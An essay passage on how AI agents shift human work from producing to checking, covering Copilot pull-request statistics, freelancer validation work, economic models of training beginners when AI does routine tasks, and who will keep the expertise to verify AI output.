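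Microsoft's .NET team, which maintains code that many other programs depend on, gave tasks to a Copilot agent for ten months and merged 535 of the agent's 878 pull requests. The agent succeeded at 85 percent of clean-up tasks but only 55 percent of tasks meant to make code run faster, and it was poor at judging how a change fitted the overall design. Reviewing code replaced writing it as the bottleneck. About two-thirds of the lines the agent added were tests, but an agent that misunderstands what a program should do can write a test that passes only if the code contains the same mistake.

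### Checking as a job

Outside software, people who use agents also seem to spend more of their effort on checking. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026) compared sessions that began with almost the same request in Perplexity's AI search tool and in its agent, Computer. The agent worked alone for 26 minutes per session, against 33 seconds for the search tool, and people's later requests shifted towards verifying and extending its work. Yang and colleagues estimate that the agent cut the time for a matched task from 269 minutes to 36.

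Users were dissatisfied with the agent's answers less than half as often as with the search tool's. But a user who misses an error has no reason to be dissatisfied. The agent probably also did some of the verifying, since users made these requests to it.

Freelancers may earn less for checking work than for producing it. Rajpal (2026), in *From Producing to Validating*, argues that clients now let AI do routine writing and coding, then hire freelancers to correct the result for less than they used to pay for original work. Rajpal has not yet published the interviews behind this claim, so it is only weak evidence about freelancing today. Translation is a better-documented precedent. Translators usually earn less for correcting a machine's draft than for translating from scratch, even though correcting a fluent but inaccurate draft can take more care.

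If good checkers are scarce, their pay may be low because clients can't recognise them. A client who could spot the errors a checker missed wouldn't have needed to hire her. Imteyaz, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Upskilling with Generative AI*, surveyed 71 freelancers and interviewed 20. Many had learned new skills with AI but struggled to prove it to clients. The study is small and concerns learning in general, but the problem should be at least as bad for checking, which leaves no finished work to show. The ability to check work could then be valuable to the economy but earn only a small expertise premium, so few people would bother to acquire it.

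Rajpal expects better models to take over the correcting too, leaving freelancers with neither their old skill nor a new one. This is a prediction, though it could come true. People who correct translations all day at least keep reading both languages closely, unlike those who stop translating.

### How beginners pay for their training

Most people who can check the work today learned by doing it. Employers have good reason not to pay for this training, because a rival can hire the person they trained. The economist Gary Becker described this problem decades ago, and Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* explains that firms get round it by having beginners do useful routine work while they learn. A law firm can charge clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate to review contracts, which pays for her training before she can leave.

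AI can now do much of that routine work. Garicano and Rayo, in *Training in the Age of AI*, model two competing effects on training. AI raises the floor, which is how much a beginner must know before she is more useful than the software. It may also raise the ceiling, which is how much a fully trained person can produce. If the ceiling is more than *e* (about 2.72) times the floor, training is certain to be at least as profitable for the employer as before AI.

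A simplified calculation shows where *e* comes from. The beginner has no savings, so she pays for her training with work. She can leave at any time and earn what she currently produces. To keep her, the firm has to teach her just fast enough for her output to grow at the interest rate *r*, so that waiting for the rest of her training is worthwhile. If she starts at an output of *L* a year and finishes at *H*, training lasts

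*T* = ln(*H* / *L*) / *r*

years. Suppose the firm keeps everything she produces until then. The growth in her output exactly offsets the interest, so the whole period is worth *L* × *T* to the firm today. Before AI, the firm could choose *L* by teaching her some basics when she arrived, and it would earn the most by choosing *L* = *H* / *e*. Once AI can do what she would have done at that level, she has to start higher.

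The table uses invented figures and an interest rate of 10 percent.

| | Starting output | Final output | Length of training | Value to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $100,000 | $272,000 | 10 years | $1,000,000 |
| AI raises the floor | $150,000 | $272,000 | 6 years | $890,000 |
| AI raises the floor further | $200,000 | $272,000 | 3 years | $610,000 |
| AI raises the ceiling too | $200,000 | $544,000 | 10 years | $2,000,000 |

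In the third row, the firm stops taking beginners if hiring and teaching one costs $700,000, because the shorter training gives it less time to earn that money back. Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) describes the same effect in a law firm, where associates who start on harder work finish their training sooner and so earn the partners less over the whole period.

Real firms pay their beginners, so every value in the table is too high. To apply the test, a firm would also have to measure what its experts produce with AI and what AI produces alone. Few firms are likely to have measured either.

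Beginners can also lose out without losing their jobs. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, models an economy in which every beginner works for one expert and acquires that expert's tacit knowledge. Each expert who produces anything hires *n* beginners, so the best experts' methods spread. In the long run, output is multiplied in each generation by

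*n*^θ

where θ is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when the very best experts are further ahead of the rest.

When machines take over some of the beginners' tasks, the best experts need fewer beginners. The rest go to work for less skilled experts who previously couldn't afford to hire anybody. Everyone still has a job, and total output jumps because the machines are better at the tasks and more experts are producing. But fewer beginners now learn from the best experts before becoming the next generation's teachers.

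In Ide's illustration, *n* falls from 1.7 to 1.2, θ is 0.5, and machines are twice as productive as beginners. His formula then gives the following output, compared with an economy that didn't automate.

| Generations since automation | Output |
|---|---|
| 0 | +68% |
| 1 | +41% |
| 2 | +19% |
| 3 | about the same |
| 4 | −16% |

Ide discounts the future as if each generation lasted ten years, so the gain takes about 30 years to disappear. These numbers illustrate the mechanism and aren't a forecast. According to AEI's *Learning by Doing* (2025), Ide estimated in an earlier version of the paper that automating 5 percent of entry-level tasks would slow American growth by 0.05 percentage points a year, and automating 30 percent would slow it by more than 0.3 points.

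A beginner who will earn far more after working for a top expert would pay for the job, but she has no money and can't borrow against the skills she would learn. Because she can't pay him, the expert ignores the value of her lost training, which is part of what society loses when he automates her job.

The model's prediction reverses if AI saves experts a lot of time on supervision. The best experts could then run more projects and take on more beginners in total, even with fewer on each project. Ide considers displacement the better fit to the evidence so far, mainly because junior hiring has fallen at firms that use AI. But no study has tracked where the juniors who weren't hired went, and he cites only news reports of graduates joining smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them. His main model also leaves out teaching by AI, such as the customer-support assistant that passed on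 the best workers' habits to thousands of others without their having to work side by side.

### When every firm makes the same saving

A saving that makes sense for one firm can leave every firm short of experts. In a hypothetical industry, 100 firms each employ 10 seniors. Seniors work for 20 years, so 50 retire every year, and each firm replaces them by starting a junior on five years of training every two years. A junior costs $90,000 a year, and before AI her work was worth about that much. AI now does most of that work for almost nothing, so she adds only $10,000 a year, and training each new senior costs her firm a net $400,000.

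A firm that stops training saves $200,000 a year. When one of its seniors retires, it can offer a rival's senior a $50,000 bonus to move. If the other 99 firms keep training, hardly anybody notices.

| Years since the change | Seniors if one firm stops training | Seniors if every firm stops |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 998 | 750 |
| 15 | 995 | 500 |
| 25 | 990 | 0 |

Even if every firm stops training new juniors, nothing seems wrong for five years, because the juniors already in training keep qualifying. By year 10, a quarter of the seniors have gone. If competition for the rest has raised their pay by $100,000 a year, the average firm pays an extra $750,000 a year, almost four times what it saves on training. Firms that start training again in year 10 get no new seniors until year 15.

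AI could also reduce the need for seniors. If each senior can do twice as much, 500 are enough, and the shortage begins after year 15 instead of year 5. Firms might foresee the shortage and train more people in time. But the firm that trains first pays the $400,000, and its rivals can still hire the trained worker away for $50,000. The actual fall in junior hiring is much smaller than in this example, and economists dispute its cause.

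### Can machines do the checking?

A shortage of human checkers matters much less if machines can check the work. Tests and AI reviewers did most of the line-by-line checking of Bun. In mathematics, once someone has written a proof in a formal language, a proof checker such as Lean verifies every step, applying the same rules regardless of the proof's length or author.

AI now also beats doctors in some tests of diagnosis, including one that Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026. A doctor less accurate than the system would often make the diagnosis worse by overruling the AI, as people did in the older experiments when the AI was better than they were.

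However, people supplied the standard in all these examples. Bun's tests reflect years of decisions about what Bun should do. A proof checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem, so a mathematician has to confirm that the formal statement means what she intended. Researchers can score a test of diagnosis only if they know the right answer to each case, and there is no answer key for a new patient.

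Someone also has to judge how well the automated checks work. The faults in the new version of Bun got past both the tests and the AI reviewers. The reviewers worked separately from the AI that wrote the code but were copies of the same model, so they may have shared some of its blind spots, as Catalini and colleagues fear. A different company's model might help, but someone would still have to measure how much.

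Finally, somebody has to pay when the work is wrong, but they don't have to be able to do the work themselves. Liability is therefore a weaker reason to keep human experts than it seems. An insurer could track a few thousand of an AI system's diagnoses until the outcomes were known, calculate the error rate and set a premium. It would need statisticians and reliable follow-up, but not a doctor who could outperform the system.

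That method works only when outcomes arrive quickly and in large numbers. An insurer can't wait 30 years to price bad pension advice, and it will see only one merger between two particular companies. So human checkers will probably matter least for work near the top of the first table, such as converting a program, and most for work near the bottom. Even there, a few people can set standards for many users, so the need for standards protects some experts but not most of the jobs in which people used to become experts.

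### Where the checkers may be

Companies that know their own systems have an advantage in checking the work. Bun's team and GitHub each had the old program, its tests and engineers who understood it. But both belong to companies that build AI tools, and a typical insurer has far fewer such engineers. A client that has outsourced all its IT may have nobody left who can check the work, like the energy company that had to hire a senior manager to rebuild its IT department.

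AI companies already do some of the checking. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* reports that more than 12,000 organisations run its AI reviewer automatically on every pull request. This is good evidence that clients are buying automated checks, but it doesn't show how many errors those checks miss. GitHub also sells the tool that writes the code, so a client that buys both has no independent check, and GitHub has little reason to publicise the errors its reviewer misses.

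The evidence on offshore suppliers is indirect. Suppliers paid for results have a reason to find errors before the client does. In the cost example, moving the checking abroad was the cheapest option as long as the checker there was equally able. India's big suppliers are still hiring thousands of graduates, while American firms have cut back on beginners in exposed jobs. If those graduates learn the work, more of the next generation of checkers will live in India. But the suppliers are laying off many of the mid-career staff who would normally teach them.

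The law protects licensed professions. American rules kept the final reading of scans with American-certified radiologists, although Indian ones cost far less. Programmers and translators have no such protection. A licence also proves only that a radiologist was once good enough, and doesn't guarantee that they can still read a scan alone after using AI for ten years.

Different groups will probably check different types of work. AI companies are well placed to check work that has a test, because they can run the test most cheaply. Professions will keep the work that legally requires a signature. Clients and offshore suppliers will compete over the rest, such as deciding whether a new payroll system suits the company that ordered it. Clients have to keep some experts of their own even to choose a supplier.

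### What might keep people able to check

Regular practice without AI is the most obvious remedy for skill loss, but nobody has properly tested it in an ordinary job. Programming contests ban AI, but they select for people who would stay skilled anyway. The Polish doctors regularly had days without AI, so if lost skill explains their lower detection rate, occasional practice is not enough. Employers might also struggle to get staff to agree to work without AI, as METR did when it recruited developers for its second trial.

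There is better evidence for seating beginners near experienced colleagues. Ide describes a study by Emanuel and colleagues of a large American company that closed its offices and later required staff to return. Younger engineers who sat near experienced ones got more feedback and later wrote better code, but they were also more likely to leave for better jobs. So this kind of training works, but other employers get part of the benefit, which is the problem Becker described.

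Kellogg Insight mentions several proposals that would change who pays for training: government grants or loans, contracts under which trainees accept lower pay for a period after they qualify, and universities that teach students enough to be more useful than AI from their first day at work. These ideas follow from Garicano and Rayo's model, and Kellogg Insight gives no results from trying them. Contracts that tie people to an employer also put the cost on the people least able to afford it.

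In the invented industry, training 50 seniors a year costs $20 million, or $20,000 a year for each senior at work. If every firm paid that amount for each of its seniors into a common fund that repaid firms for training juniors, no firm would save money by leaving the training to others. The hard part would be making sure firms taught the juniors and didn't just collect the payment.

Required sign-off is already common, and in American radiology it kept experts employed and responsible. But a signature doesn't guarantee a careful review. In the mammogram experiment, even very experienced radiologists often accepted wrong suggestions. The .NET team, which keeps full responsibility for whatever it releases, seems to take review seriously, since it had merged only 61 percent of the agent's pull requests. A 99 percent approval rate would be harder to interpret, because it could mean that the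 agent was excellent or that the team had stopped reading its work.

An employer can test its checkers by planting known errors in the work and counting how many they catch. This costs little and measures the share of errors they miss, which is one of the numbers a firm needs to work out whether AI saves it money. The planted errors have to resemble the ones AI makes, including omissions, so somebody who knows the work well has to design them.
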